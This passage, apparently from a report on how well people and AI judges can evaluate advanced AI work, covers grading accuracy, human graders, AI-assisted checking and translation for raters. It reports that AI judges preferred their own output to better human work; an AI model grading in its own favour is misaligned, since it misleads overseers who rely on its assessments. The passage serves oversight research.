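Some of the errors may be easy to reduce. Fable 5 scored 48% at its lowest reasoning effort and 60% at its highest. Models also gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question it was responding to, despite instructions not to. When Baig and colleagues removed the question, accuracy rose by 17 percentage points on the 18 pairs where both proposals answered the same question, which is only about three more correct choices.

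AI judges also seem to favour AI work. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none met the standard the organisation expects of its employees. In the research tasks, the models preferred their own output to better work by people. A developer who used such a model to audit the unreadable share would count some poor work as competent.

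Human graders still noticed differences that standard tests missed. GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 score nearly the same on Epoch AI's benchmark index, but when Epoch AI's staff graded the models' work on real tasks by hand, Astra averaged 65%, 17 points below Fable. The staff were judging work in their own field, so this is a best case for human judgement. The result is moderate evidence that people can still judge such work and that AI judges are not yet ready to replace them, but it doesn't show a trend.

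### What AI help adds to human judgement

AI can also increase J. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI #196* that Claude cut the 17-million-line proof of the Riemann hypothesis by 99.6%. This made the proof short enough for one person to read, but the example is unusual because a computer can check the shortened proof, and most AI-written summaries have no such check.

Agents may also be better at checking some things than at building others. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that OpenAI's agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for inference, the running of a trained model. If checking were generally easier for AI than building, AI help for reviewers could keep pace with the work they review. But the comparison is only weak support for this optimistic view, because failing training runs often show visible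 symptoms, while a program that quietly deletes old records does not.

OpenAI released its mathematics papers on October 6 and withdrew three the next day, after a sign error undermined an argument and the work that depended on it. According to The Rundown AI, it revised 14 others the same day and made further corrections later in the month. The speed of the corrections suggests that people can find errors in this work once they look, but they found these errors only after publication.

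The optimistic case is stronger for languages than it first appears, because a model that can answer well in Swahili can probably also translate Swahili into English. English-speaking raters may therefore be able to read each language, through translation, at about the time the model masters it. In the *RASHID* experiments, dictionaries and examples helped GPT-5.1 understand a disguised language more than they helped it write one. If this holds for real languages, models could produce useful English translations from a language before they can answer competently in it.

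Whether translation reduces the unreadable share depends on how much raters can learn from it. A developer could test this by putting a serious error, such as a wrong dose of medicine, into one answer in each pair of Swahili answers and having Swahili speakers confirm that the other is better. English-speaking raters would then choose between the answers, first without translations and then with them. If their accuracy rose from 50% to 80%, the share of pairs they could judge (q) would rise from 0 to 60%.
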